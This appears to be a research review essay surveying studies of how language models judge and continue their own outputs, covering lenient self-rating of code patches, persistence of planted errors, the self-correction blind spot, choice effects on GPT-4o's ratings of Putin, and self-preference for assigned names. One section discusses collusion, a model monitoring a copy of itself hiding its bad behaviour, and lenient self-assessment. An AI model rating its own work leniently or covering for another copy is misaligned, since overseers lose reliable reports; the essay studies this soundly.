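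The agents had not made these mistakes, so position can matter a lot even for off-policy text. But repeating a claim also draws attention to it, so the comparison changed more than position. When the researchers tested this with one model, just setting the claim apart with brackets or tags accounted for part of the increase, and attributing it to an outside source added more. The agents also often reached the right answer without mentioning the false claim, so position affected whether they reported an error more than whether it misled them.

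### Three explanations that remain

Khullar and colleagues take the stronger on-policy effect as a sign that models somehow recognize their own answers. But St. Amand and colleagues found that models did little better than chance when asked whether a single reply in the assistant turn was theirs. A model might respond to signs of authorship that it cannot report. In that case, "recognition" could mean only that the model's own text affects it differently from other text, which requires no self-model.

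The model may also have a blind spot, like the repeated minus sign, that affects both how it writes a patch and how it rates one. On its own, this doesn't explain the effect of the format, because the blind spot should raise the baseline rating too. In the LessWrong discussion, Khullar and colleagues reported that at baseline, models were barely more lenient toward their own patches than toward other models' patches. That result also counts against familiarity, since a model's own code should be just as familiar in a new conversation.

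The result is also unexpected, given how lenient GPT-5 was toward its own failing programs in Pombal and colleagues' study. Those verdicts concerned single failed tests, and an average over whole patches could hide that kind of error. A context-dependent blind spot could still explain the effect of the format. The model may repeat its incomplete interpretation of the problem when it sees the original request and its first attempt, while a new prompt may lead it to start from a different question.

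The leniency could also come from how well a patch fits the text before it. A model assigns high probability to its own patch as a continuation of the conversation. Another model's patch may take an approach that doesn't fit the conversation, and the mismatch could lead the judge to rate it more harshly. This would be a broader version of the conditioning account, and it would not require the model to identify who wrote the patch.

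One could test the text-prediction explanation by measuring how surprising each patch is to the judge when it appears in the assistant turn. If other models' patches were treated as leniently when they were equally unsurprising, authorship would not be needed to explain the leniency. A reader in the LessWrong discussion suggested separating the effect of the patch from the effect of the work leading up to it. Removing that work but leaving the patch in the assistant turn would show how much the work contributes.

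### Leniency without scheming

Researchers who study AI monitoring worry about collusion, where a model assigned to monitor a copy of itself deliberately conceals the copy's bad behavior. A lenient self-rating can also leave bad behavior undetected. But Khullar and colleagues think scheming, the deliberate and hidden pursuit of a model's own goals, is very unlikely to have caused the leniency they observed. They think producing an action acts as a commitment that biases the model's later judgment of it. They conclude that ruling out scheming does not rule out failures that look like collusion, and that such failures are not decisive evidence of scheming.

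Both conclusions are reasonable, but the experiments were not designed to detect a motive. Khullar and colleagues did not vary what a model stood to gain or lose from a rating. The email task includes a threat to replace the model, but the study compares positions in the conversation, not levels of threat. The weak effect of the labels is the best evidence against a motive, provided the models believed the labels.

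A model could also rate its own actions leniently because it imitates human habits, without any plan to defend itself. People tend to blame circumstances when they fail and personal faults when others fail. *Taming Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Agents via Dialectical Alignment* (2026) reports a similar pattern in language models. For most models, switching an agent between the actor's and the observer's perspective triggered the pattern in over 20% of ambiguous failures.

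### Accepting a correction to its own draft

If models favor what they have just written, they might also resist correcting it. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (Guey and Bougault, 2026) tested this and found no such resistance. The tasks came from IFEval, a benchmark with instructions such as writing entirely in capitals or including a certain word. The benchmark's checking program identified drafts that broke an instruction and confirmed that a small edit fixed the problem without breaking anything else.

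The model that wrote the draft decided, in the same conversation, whether to accept the edit. A fresh reader, a model from a different family, made the same decision in a new conversation. Neither was told that the edit had passed a check. Guey and Bougault defined the gap as the drafting model's rejection rate minus the fresh reader's, so a positive gap would mean that drafting models rejected valid corrections more often.

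| Author of the draft | Drafts | Rejected by author | Rejected by fresh reader | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 34 | 13.7% | 8.8% | +4.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 19 | 17.5% | 15.8% | +1.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 19 | 15.8% | 29.8% | −14.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13 | 15.4% | 43.6% | −28.2 |
| All four | 85 | 15.3% | 20.4% | −5.1 |

Across all 85 comparisons, the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from −12.9 to +2.7 points, which includes zero. If anything, the authors were slightly more willing than fresh readers to accept corrections. In an earlier trial with two models and 27 drafts, authors and fresh readers both accepted 84% of the edits.

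Guey and Bougault caution that a study of this size can't exclude effects smaller than about 13 points. The interval is lopsided, though, and is consistent with authors being considerably more receptive than fresh readers but at most 2.7 points more resistant. Taken at face value, this is fairly strong evidence against a large defensive tendency in these models.

However, the interval reflects only chance variation between drafts. It does not account for differences in strictness between models, and a strict fresh reader makes the author look receptive by comparison. Suppose model A rejects 10% of all valid edits and model B rejects 30%, whoever wrote the draft. Comparing A as author with B as fresh reader gives a gap of −20 percentage points, although neither model treats its own drafts differently.

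In the LessWrong discussion of Khullar and colleagues' study, a reader proposed a comparison that avoids this problem. Applied to rejection rates, it is

gap = ½ × [r(A, A) + r(B, B)] − ½ × [r(A, B) + r(B, A)]

where r(A, B) is the rate at which A rejects edits to B's drafts. In the example, both halves equal 20%, so the gap is zero. Guey and Bougault did rotate the families between the two roles, but the numbers of drafts were too uneven for the differences to cancel fully.

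Differences in strictness between reviewers can be larger than any self-favoring. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), three research agents reviewed one another's papers, and the strictest reviewer's average score was 2.8 points below the most lenient reviewer's. Codex gave every agent's papers their lowest scores, and Kimi Code gave them their highest.

However, strictness doesn't fully explain the results in the table. The fresh readers of Llama's drafts came from the other three families, which rejected only 14% to 18% of the edits to their own drafts but 44% of the edits to Llama's. They may have been more receptive to edits when the draft was their own, or the 13 Llama drafts may have been unusual.

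Guey and Bougault also examined the reasons authors gave for rejecting an edit. In 38 of 39 cases, the author pointed to a flaw, such as a required name breaking a limerick's rhyme scheme. In the other case, the author simply preferred the original. This is weak evidence against defensiveness, because a model defending its draft would also need a respectable reason. The researchers did not classify the fresh readers' reasons, so the two groups cannot be compared.

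### Noticing a fault and conceding one

In the coding study, the model had to find the fault itself, while in the revision study someone had already found a fault and offered a remedy, so the model only had to agree. An agent could overlook the header-only crash when rating its patch and still accept a fix for it. Models also tend to defer to suggestions, as Gemma did when it gave opposing advice too much weight, and this tendency could hide some reluctance to change a draft.

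Checkable criteria may explain part of the difference, but they don't remove self-favoring alone. Pombal and colleagues found a statistically significant preference in only two of twelve judges on IFEval, but in most of them on LiveCodeBench's unit tests. A program can check both, but for a model, a reply that isn't in capitals is easy to spot, while predicting a crash requires working through the code. Leniency may therefore depend on how hard the failure is for the judge to detect. Guey and Bougault chose mid-tier models because stronger ones make few mistakes on IFEval, so their result may not apply to stronger models doing harder work.

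The choice of fresh reader also matters. Khullar and colleagues compared a model with itself in a new conversation, so differences in strictness between models could not affect the result. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) also used one model throughout but found little benefit from a new conversation. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation scripts, and Song planted five errors in each. The model then reviewed each piece either with the full history or in a new session that contained only the piece.

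Song scored the reviews with F1, which combines the share of reported errors that were real with the share of planted errors that the review found. Review in a new session scored 28.6% and a single review in the original session scored 27.1%, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.26). A second review in the original session scored 21.7%, significantly worse than the new session. But the reviews in the original session were in Korean and those in the new session were in English, which may have affected the scores. Song also excluded one set of reviews from the original session because its records could not be verified. Including it would have made the new session's advantage over a single review significant.

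Because Song had planted the errors, the model was looking for mistakes it had not made. Khullar and colleagues' coding results suggest that a new conversation would help less with such mistakes than with the model's own. To test this, researchers could have a model review its own failing patches in the original conversation and in a new one, first without help and then with a correct fix to compare. If the leniency disappeared once the model saw the fix, the main problem would be failing to notice the fault. If the model still rejected the fix more often in the original conversation, failing to notice the fault could not fully explain the leniency.

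## Continuing one's own mistakes

A model that rates its own failing patch too highly could be defending it. Self-defense is a less natural explanation when a model follows its own mistakes with more mistakes in a task where making another has no benefit for it. Researchers have set up such tasks by writing errors into a model's history and observing what it does next.

### Errors that lead to more errors

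*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tests models on a very easy task repeated over many turns. The prompt contains a dictionary that gives each of 100 five-letter words a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn the user names a word, and the model looks up its number, adds it to a running total and replies with the new total and nothing else. If the total is 57 and the next word is "doubt", worth −64, the correct reply is −7. Nearly all the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models got the first turn right. But within 15 turns, even the best of them, with 32 billion parameters, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs.

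A constant error rate of 5% per turn would have much the same result after 14 turns. However, the error rate rose as the task went on, either because the context was getting longer or because it now contained mistakes. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier replies with artificial ones, varied the share that were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free history, accuracy was already lower than at the start, which is an effect of length. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong replies rose, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning.

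Increasing model size helped with long histories but not with the errors in them. Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and the largest Qwen3 model, each with over 200 billion parameters, were nearly perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history, but their accuracy still fell as the share of errors rose.

These errors are new, because Sinha and colleagues count a turn as correct if the model adds the right number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong. Suppose the true total is 57, the history shows 60, and the next word is worth 10. A reply of 70 counts as correct, while 67, the true total, counts as wrong. Some of the fall in accuracy could therefore come from models correcting earlier mistakes. This is unlikely to explain much of the fall, because correcting an old error means adding many numbers at once, and without written reasoning even the large models could not reliably add more than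 about six.

Conditioning on the earlier text easily explains the result. A history full of wrong totals looks like the work of someone who is bad at sums, so another wrong total is a likely continuation. A model that conditions on its history continues a bad record as readily as a good one, although here it matches the quality of the earlier replies rather than their exact content.

A motive to defend earlier answers would not explain new mistakes, since a new mistake neither hides nor justifies the old ones. A model that had noticed its errors and wanted to protect its record should repair or excuse them, and a model that had not noticed them would have nothing to defend. The task left no room for excuses and the scoring penalized repair, but neither constraint gave the model a reason to add incorrectly. Conditioning on earlier errors can therefore make a model persist in bad work without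 any motive, though a motive could still operate in other tasks.

### Whose error it is

In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3 8B number a long series of records and at one point raised the number in the model's own reply by 10. The model continued from the wrong number in all 20 runs. This is weak evidence about motives, because the task required the model to carry the count forward. In another 20 runs, a reminder of the true count preceded every later record, and the model returned to the right number within two steps each time. If it had been defending its count, it would have had some reason to resist the reminders.

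If authorship doesn't matter, a user's error should lower accuracy as much as the model's own. *Pigeonholing* (Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues, 2026) tested this with GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On coding problems, accuracy fell by 36% on average when the error appeared in the assistant's earlier replies and by 45% when the user suggested it. On spatial reasoning problems, it fell by 37% and 39%. The similar drops fit the narrow conditioning account, but the coding comparison is uneven because the assistant's error appeared five times and the user's only once.

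The result was different for opinions. The models abandoned their usual stance on a controversial claim in 28% of replies when the opposite stance appeared as their own earlier answer, and in 18% when the user held it. This agrees with Wang and Koch's finding that some models adopt a position more readily when told it was theirs.

Models also repeat themselves when there is no mistake to defend. Nam and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a set of real users' questions 50 times each, and it wrote about 49 different replies per question. After they put five copies of one of its replies into the conversation history, that number fell to about 8.

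### The self-correction blind spot

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, studied whether models correct an error without being asked. In one condition, the user asks what 1 + 1 is, and a prefill in the assistant turn reads "The answer is 3." The model can add to this or end its turn. In the other condition, the same wrong answer appears in the user's message, and the model writes a reply. Tsui compares how often the model reaches the right answer in each case:

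blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the assistant turn) / (accuracy with the error in the user turn)

On grade-school math problems with a planted mistake, Llama 3.1 8B reached the right answer 1.9% of the time when the mistake was in its own turn and 65.2% when it was in the user's. Its blind spot, the relative drop in accuracy, was 97% (1 − 0.019/0.652). The average blind spot across 14 open models that do not reason before answering was 64.5%. Because the measure is a ratio, it can make a small difference look large. On harder problems, the same model's accuracy was 2.0% when the mistake was in its own turn and 18.1% when it was in the user's, so a gap of only 16 percentage points gave a blind spot of 89%.

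A model that corrects an error in a user's message evidently has the knowledge to correct it. But the two conditions differ in more than who seems to have made the error. A user's message calls for a reply, and a reply to a question normally contains the right answer. After "The answer is 3." in the assistant turn, the reply looks complete, so the model is most likely to end it there. Tsui acknowledges that the design cannot separate these differences, and limits the claim to conversational role, not authorship.

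The models had not generated the planted errors themselves, so recognition of their own work cannot explain why they left the errors alone. This need not conflict with the coding study by Khullar and colleagues, where other models' patches were rated little higher when they appeared in the assistant turn, because the tasks differed. The models in that study were prompted for a rating, whereas Tsui's had to interrupt a reply that nobody had questioned.

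### What "Wait" does

Adding the word "Wait" after the planted error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, without further training. Other words that often introduce a correction also worked. The table shows how often the 14 models reached the right answer.

| Condition | Trivial questions | Grade-school math | Harder math |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in the assistant turn | 50% | 18% | 20% |
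| The same, followed by "However" | 90% | 60% | 44% |
| The same, followed by "But" | 92% | 61% | 43% |
| The same, followed by "Wait" | 96% | 80% | 50% |
| Error in the user turn | 91% | 88% | 62% |

Adding "Wait" after an answer doesn't identify the mistake or change what the model stands to gain or lose. If the model had a motive to defend its answer, it should still have that motive, and it could continue with "Wait, let me confirm that" and a justification. On the conditioning account, "Wait" matters because the text after it often revises what came before. It might also work as a hint that something is wrong. Adding it after correct answers would show how often it makes models abandon those too.

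Tsui also found that a model's internal activations differ depending on whether the error is in the user's turn or the assistant's. For Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, Tsui computed the average difference between the two cases, then shifted the activations toward the user-turn state while leaving the error in the assistant's turn. This raised Llama's accuracy on the grade-school problems from 1.9% to 25.8%, while a random shift of the same size had no effect. "Wait" barely moved the activations in this direction, so it seems to work in another way.

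### Few corrections in the training data

Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data that rarely shows an assistant correcting itself in the middle of a reply. People who write or choose example replies prefer polished ones. In five ordinary collections of post-training data, the median example contained none of the words Tsui counted as correction markers. In two collections written by reasoning models, the medians were 30 and 170. These counts exaggerate the contrast somewhat, because reasoning models write much longer texts and the list of markers includes common words such as "but" and "no".

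Training provides stronger evidence. Tsui trained Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 reasoning examples, and its blind spot shrank by 76%. Over 98% of the examples came from outside mathematics, but the model improved on math problems, so it had probably learned a general habit of correction. On the grade-school problems, its accuracy rose from 1.9% to 36.3% when the error was in its own turn, but fell from 65.2% to 55.6% when the error was in the user's turn. Without that fall, the blind spot would have looked larger, at 44% instead of the reported 35%.

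But corrections in the training data are not always enough. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) inserted artificial errors into chains of reasoning and trained models to recognize and correct them (*Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*). Self-correction did not improve significantly, even on simple tasks. Models that caught an error often repeated it, and what they had learned from artificial errors transferred poorly to the models' own errors. Nam and colleagues had more success using reinforcement learning to reward models for reaching the right answer despite errors in the context. Those models resisted planted mistakes better, but did not reliably get better at fixing their own over several attempts.

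### Errors the model actually made

The 64.5% figure describes planted errors, and the same measure is misleading for errors the model makes itself. Suppose a model makes 100 mistakes and corrects 60 of them as it writes. A researcher who collects mistakes from its finished answers finds only the other 40, so the calculation omits the 60 it corrected. Its correction rate for those 40 in its own text is zero by construction, so the formula gives a blind spot of 100% if the model corrects even one of them in a user's message.

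Tsui therefore reports only the share of on-policy errors that the model corrects when a user presents them. This share was between 4.3% and 10.8% across three small models and two sources of errors. Tsui treats these figures as a lower bound on the errors that a model had the knowledge to catch. Even this bound may be too high, because some of the corrections could come from simply trying again. In the study by Kumaran and colleagues, Gemma changed roughly 12% of its answers on an uninformed second look. A fairer baseline would be a fresh attempt at the same question without the error.

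Most of the errors these models left in their own answers were therefore errors they also failed to correct in a user's message. For such errors, lack of knowledge may matter more than whether the text is in the model's turn or the user's.

### A formal account

Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, try to derive the blind spot mathematically. They write h(t) for the model's internal state at token t, and J(t) for the matrix that describes how a small change in h(t−1) alters h(t). Multiplying these matrices over T tokens gives F, which describes how a small disturbance at the beginning affects the state at the end. The spectral radius of F, ρ, is the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues. When F is applied repeatedly, disturbances die out if ρ is below 1, and at least one grows if ρ is above 1. Their main theorem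 is that a model has the blind spot if and only if ρ is at least 1.

The theorem assumes that each J(t) is bounded, that F has a single leading eigenvalue, and that each state equals the previous token's state plus a change. The last assumption does not hold for a standard transformer, the type of network behind these language models. A transformer builds each token's state layer by layer, starting from the token itself, and uses attention to draw on earlier tokens.

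The proof also treats an error in the model's own output as a disturbance of its internal state, and an external error as an ordinary token. In the theory, this difference produces the blind spot, but Tsui's experiment did not include it, since both errors were inserted text.

For correction markers, Petrova and Vejsiu define a strength κ between 0 and 1 and claim that a marker works if and only if

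κ > (1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ)

They estimate κ at 0.243 for "Wait", well above the threshold of 0.026 that the formula gives for ρ = 0.95. But according to their main theorem, a model with ρ = 0.95 has no blind spot to remove. When ρ is 1 or more, the threshold is zero or negative, and they call it "vacuous". The calculation in their proof also gives the opposite inequality, with κ below the threshold.

The experiments don't make up for the theory's flaws, so the blind spot still lacks a sound formal explanation. Petrova and Vejsiu report an average blind spot of 64.5% for four language models, the same figure Tsui reports for 14, but the four rates they list separately average about 36%.

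### Reasoning models

Models that reason before answering do much better on both tests. The Qwen3 thinking models' accuracy at turn 100 of the running sum stayed stable even when every earlier total was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained these models to produce correct results more than likely continuations, and that they handle each turn more independently because the software removes their earlier reasoning from the context. Asking ordinary models to reason step by step did not remove the effect, but keeping only the most recent turns in the context reduced it.

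Sinha and colleagues also observed that the thinking models did not refer back to their earlier answers. This is puzzling, because the scoring rule would count a total recomputed from the beginning as wrong. Unless the researchers scored this test differently, the models must have added correctly to the last total, whether or not it was right. They would then have stopped making new errors without correcting the old ones.

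Tsui's results show more directly that models can repair errors in their own turns. When Tsui planted an error in its turn, Qwen3 32B reached the right answer in 4.5% of cases with thinking switched off, 79.3% with "Wait" added, and 89.4% with thinking switched on. The weights were the same each time, so the model was already able to correct these errors. Reasoning models in general had a small or negative blind spot. Claude Sonnet 4, one of two closed models Tsui tested separately, had a blind spot of 41.4%.

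Reasoning only partly protects models from continuing their own mistakes. The errors that Nam and colleagues planted also lowered the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was allowed limited thinking. According to *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026), thinking models recover from detected failures two to three times as often as ordinary ones on tasks that reward step-by-step work, but less often on LogiQA2, a logic benchmark. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) reports that even changing the style of a model's reasoning can impair its recovery. In the study by Khullar and colleagues, more reasoning did not reliably make self-ratings less lenient, so that leniency may have a different cause from self-conditioning.

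More recent models still have trouble with errors in an agent's history, but simple copying does not explain how they respond. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 take over tasks, such as filling in a weekly plan, in which another model had already entered a wrong value. The agents got 51% of the next few entries right when given a neutral note, and 66% when the note identified the error and gave the correct value. In other runs, the researchers edited the history so that the agent appeared to have entered the correct value, while the plan still contained the wrong one. This lowered the share of correct entries from 50% to 44%, although an agent that copied values from its history should have done better. The agents may have used the history to see what remained to be done, and so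 left alone an entry that it showed as finished.

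## Essays written by choice and identities assigned by prompt

Wrong totals in a model's history lead to more wrong totals, which can be explained without assuming the model has a self. Two studies by the psychologists Steven Lehr and Mahzarin Banaji, each with different coauthors, report behavior that seems harder to explain without one. In one, GPT-4o's ratings of Vladimir Putin shifted further when it had nominally chosen which side to argue. In the other, models matched flattering words with whichever name the researchers had assigned to the model.

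### An essay for or against Putin

People who write an essay against their own view often shift toward the essay's position afterwards. This happens mainly when they believe they chose to write it, since an order from someone else would be enough to explain why they did. Psychologists call the method of having people write such essays induced compliance. Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) applied it to GPT-4o in *Kernels of Selfhood*.

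The model wrote an essay of about 600 words in the ChatGPT web interface, supposedly as material for a future study. It then rated Putin's leadership, effect on Russia, economic policies and vision on four seven-point scales. The user introduced the ratings as an unrelated task and told the model not to base them on the essay. The researchers asked each question in a separate branch of the conversation so that no rating could affect another. In a first study of 150 conversations, the ratings still followed the essay's slant. Lehr and colleagues accepted that this could happen simply because a favorable essay in the context makes favorable text more likely.

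Their second study, with 900 conversations, also varied whether GPT-4o was offered a choice. In half of them, the user wrote, "You can freely choose which type of essay to write," but added that the researchers already had essays on one side and needed more on the other. In the rest, the user said that GPT-4o "must" write for a given side and ended with an order such as "I insist you write a positive essay about Putin." Control essays were about the normal distribution, also with either a nominal choice or an order. The table gives the average rating of Putin in standard deviations above or below the overall mean.

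| Essay | Ordered | Nominally chosen |
|---|---|---|
| For Putin | 0.85 | 1.24 |
| On the normal distribution | −0.10 | 0.01 |
| Against Putin | −0.91 | −1.08 |

The gap in average scores between the essays for and against Putin grew from 1.76 without choice to 2.32 with it. Lehr and colleagues report it as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of scores within the groups. That spread was about 0.55 in both cases, so d was 3.23 without choice and 4.18 with it. They call these effects enormous by the standards of human research, but the comparison with people is not very informative, because repeated runs of one model tend to vary less than different people do, and a smaller spread gives a larger d for the same shift.

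About three quarters of the gap appeared even when GPT-4o was ordered to write the essay. People usually shift little or not at all when ordered to write. GPT-4o therefore resembles people in shifting more after a choice, but it shifts more than they do without one. Lehr and colleagues suggest that the shift comes from both the ordinary influence of the context and a second process that responds to choice.

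GPT-4o might also have written better essays when the prompt gave it more freedom, and better essays could have influenced its ratings more. To check, the researchers had Claude 3.5 score all 600 Putin essays on the writer's apparent opinion of Putin, how positively the essay portrayed him, how clear it was and how satisfying its argument would be. Adjusting for these scores barely reduced the effect of choice. Four scores from one judge can't capture everything in an essay, but they should have reflected a large difference in persuasiveness.

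### From choice to selfhood

The argument from this result to a self runs roughly as follows:

1. GPT-4o's ratings moved further toward the essay after a nominal choice than after an order.
2. Differences in the quality of the essays do not explain this.
3. If the essay had affected the ratings only as text in the context, choice would have made no difference.
4. So part of the shift resembles the human drive for consistency, which is sensitive to choice.
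5. Every major theory of that drive, including both dissonance and self-perception theory, assumes a self as a point of reference.
6. So GPT-4o has a functional counterpart of a self.

Lehr and colleagues think the effect is most likely "a kind of emergent mimicry" of people, though they say they cannot tell how closely its mechanism resembles the human one. They do not claim that GPT-4o is conscious or has free will, but they hold that if an agent's choice affects its consistency, there must logically be an agent, at least as a point of reference.

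Premise 3 is the weakest. An offer of a choice and an order are both text in the context. The result refutes the theory that only the essay's slant matters, but hardly anyone who explains the ratings by the context needs to hold that theory.

Premise 5 concerns why choice matters in people, but other systems might show the same effect for a different reason. Praise of Putin written under orders reveals little about the writer's opinion, while freely written praise reveals more. Bem thought people draw this inference about themselves, but anyone can draw it about someone else. A model that predicts how the Assistant will rate Putin could draw it about the Assistant, just as it could infer what a character in a novel thinks. The ratings would then shift more after a freely chosen essay than after an assigned one, even if the model had no drive to keep the Assistant's opinions consistent.

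One could test this by showing the conversation to a different model, as a transcript from an unnamed assistant, and asking it to predict that assistant's ratings of Putin. If the predictions shifted more when the essay was written by choice, by about as much as GPT-4o's ratings did, an inference about the writer would be enough to explain the effect. Lehr and colleagues might reply that the Assistant is the point of reference they had in mind. That would be consistent, but "selfhood" would then apply to any character whose opinions a model can track.

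### The commentary and the reply

Cummins and colleagues objected that nothing in the study distinguishes the effect of choice from a model's ordinary sensitivity to wording. Their concern is reasonable for GPT-4o, because Wang and Koch made it adopt planted moral positions far more often just by putting "Note that" before "your previous answer", an effect that no theory of the self predicts.

The two Putin prompts also differ in ways other than choice. The prompt that orders an essay is more insistent and states the required side several times, while the prompt that offers a choice mentions a shortage of essays. The large sample doesn't help much, because the 900 conversations repeat only six opening prompts. They show that the effect is reliable for these prompts, but not that choice causes it. A better study would use many versions of each condition. For example, a coin toss could decide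 which essay the model writes, which would remove the choice without insistent wording.

Compared with the controls, choice raised ratings of Putin by 0.29 after an essay for him and lowered them by 0.27 after an essay against him. If the wording of the prompts caused this, it must have strengthened the influence of the essay, because a general effect of tone would have moved both ratings in the same direction. An insistent tone might still lower every rating, and the control ratings were about 0.1 lower after an order, although that difference is small enough to be chance.

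Cummins and colleagues also ran new experiments to support their claim that authorship makes no difference to the model. They repeated the first Putin study three times, in the chat interface, through OpenAI's API (which lets programs use a model directly), and in a single message with tags showing who had written each part. The model wrote the essay in some runs and the user supplied it in others, and the ratings followed the essay's slant every time.

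These experiments show that the basic shift doesn't require the model to have written the essay. However, Lehr and colleagues had already acknowledged that the context might explain their first study, and they based their argument for a self on the second. Cummins and colleagues did not vary choice, so their data do not affect the main evidence.

In *Reply to Cummins et al*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) rejected the charge of anthropomorphism because they had claimed that GPT-4o mimics dissonance, not that it is sentient. They also presented new data that, in their view, invalidate the commentary's evidence. Even if the data do invalidate it, and authorship matters to the basic shift, the choice effect would still need a separate explanation.

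Swapping the essays between conditions would test that effect more directly. The researchers could take an essay that GPT-4o was told to write and prefill it in the assistant turn after the offer of a choice. If the ratings then moved as far as they do after a real choice, the effect would not depend on the model having chosen anything. This outcome is likely, because GPT-4o can carry over only the words in the conversation from choosing to rating. The ratings would depend on what those words imply about the writer, which a model predicting a character could use as easily as a model with a self.

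### Whether GPT-4o knew the experiment

Alternatively, GPT-4o may have learned about induced compliance from its training data and produced the expected result. Psychologists have described these experiments in print since the 1950s, including which result goes with which instructions, though Lehr and colleagues find it surprising that consistency effects are embedded in language at all. The line about choosing freely, with the hint that one side would be more useful, came from experiments on people.

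*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) examines this kind of contamination by presenting each classic experiment in four versions. The prompt either names the experiment or presents it as a routine task without psychological vocabulary, and the content is either the textbook version or an invented one with the same structure. Most of the results come from gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model.

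In Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, participants judge the length of lines after several other people have all given the same wrong answer, and about a third go along with the group. When the prompt presented this as a routine task, gpt-oss-120B never conformed. When the prompt named the Asch experiment, it conformed in 83% of trials, sometimes after stating the correct answer. When the prompt named the experiment but used strings of symbols instead of lines, it conformed in 39% of trials. Two Llama models hardly conformed in any of these versions. But when the prompt named the experiment and also described the model as agreeable, Llama 3.3 70B conformed in 46% of trials with lines and only 4% with symbols. A model that remembered the textbook case would be expected to conform more with lines than with symbols.

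The results for framing were different. In the classic scenario, people prefer a sure option to a gamble when the outcomes are described as lives saved, but not when the same outcomes are described as lives lost. The difference between the two framings in how often gpt-oss-120B chose the sure option was 2 percentage points without the name and 62 with it. On an invented logistics scenario, the difference with the name was 79 points. If the model were reciting the textbook result, the effect should be largest on the textbook scenario. Bose points out that the model could still have learned a more general pattern for how framing experiments turn out, and that this comparison rests on one scenario of each kind.

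Naming the experiment did not always help. People often continue a failing project because they have already spent money on it. This sunk cost effect is famous, but gpt-oss-120B did not show it to a meaningful degree in any version.

These results make contamination a less obvious explanation for the Putin ratings. Knowledge of a well-known effect was not enough to produce it in gpt-oss-120B, and conformity and framing effects appeared only when the prompt named the experiment. Lehr and colleagues never mentioned dissonance to GPT-4o, but their prompt referred to "stimulus materials" and to "subjects in these experiments", which gave more hints than Bose's routine tasks did. Bose did not test induced compliance, GPT-4o, or whether partial hints are enough.

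*Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025), which Cummins and colleagues cite, argues that models cannot simulate people in situations too far from their training data. Induced compliance is well covered by that data, so a match with the human result is weak evidence of a shared process. Researchers could move the experiment further from the training data by having the model write about an invented official in an invented country, with all the facts in the prompt, and by presenting the choice in ordinary language, such as an editor letting the model pick one of two assignments.

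The prompt could also falsely state that research shows people change their views more after an order than after a choice. If GPT-4o's ratings then followed the false finding, the model would be fitting its ratings to the expected result. If the ratings still changed more after a choice, textbook knowledge would be a poor explanation, but the inference about a writer would still be a good explanation.

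### A preference for the assigned name

Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, manipulated the self more directly by assigning models different identities. In their word-association task, the prompt lists eight good words, such as "love" and "wonderful", and eight bad ones, such as "war" and "failure". For each word, the model picks one of two names, such as GPT or Gemini. The score is the share of pairings that favor the model's own name, so 50% means no preference.

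On the public websites, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 scored between 87% and 98% against each rival. In one reply, GPT-4o gave all the good words to GPT and all the bad ones to Gemini, citing the names' "general perceived brand persona". But when the researchers ran the task through OpenAI's API, GPT-4o scored only 53% against Gemini and 51% against Claude, and neither score differed significantly from 50%.

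The likely reason was the system prompt, a set of instructions that an operator places before a conversation. On the ChatGPT website it apparently began by telling the model that it was ChatGPT, trained by OpenAI. The API supplied no such line, and GPT-4o did not reliably know what it was. When the researchers asked which version of Claude it was, it answered that it was Claude 2.0, and so did Gemini 2.0 Flash. (The question invited the mistake, but a model with a firm idea of its identity would have corrected it.)

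Lehr and colleagues then added one line to the system prompt, telling the model either its true identity or its rival's. They also repeated the task with "me" words, such as "I" and "mine", and "not me" words, such as "they" and "theirs", to see whether the model had accepted the identity. Each percentage in the table is the share of pairings that linked the model's real name with good or "me" words and its rival's name with bad or "not me" words.

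| Model and rival | Good words, true identity | Good words, rival's identity | "Me" words, true identity | "Me" words, rival's identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Gemini | 94% | 0.2% | 98% | 6% |
| GPT-4o, Claude | 91% | 0.4% | 99% | 0.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT | 99% | 56% | 81% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude | 90% | 12% | 77% | 4% |

GPT-4o again preferred its own name when given its true identity. When the line said that it was Claude, it gave nearly all the good words to Claude. Only Gemini's preference for itself over GPT did not reverse, but Gemini had only half accepted the identity of ChatGPT, dividing the "me" words almost evenly. Models from the Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral families also preferred their own names under their true identities, and this preference weakened or reversed under a false one.

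### Why familiarity does not explain it

Familiarity cannot explain these reversals, because GPT-4o's weights, the names and the list of words were the same whether the system prompt called it ChatGPT or Claude. If GPT-4o favored the more familiar name, it should have favored the same name both times.

The researchers repeated the experiment with Kingo, a fictional model from a fictional company called Ramp AI. Models assigned the identity of Kingo preferred Kingo, and also preferred Ramp AI to the real company. If familiarity decided the preference, they should have favored the famous names over ones they had never seen.

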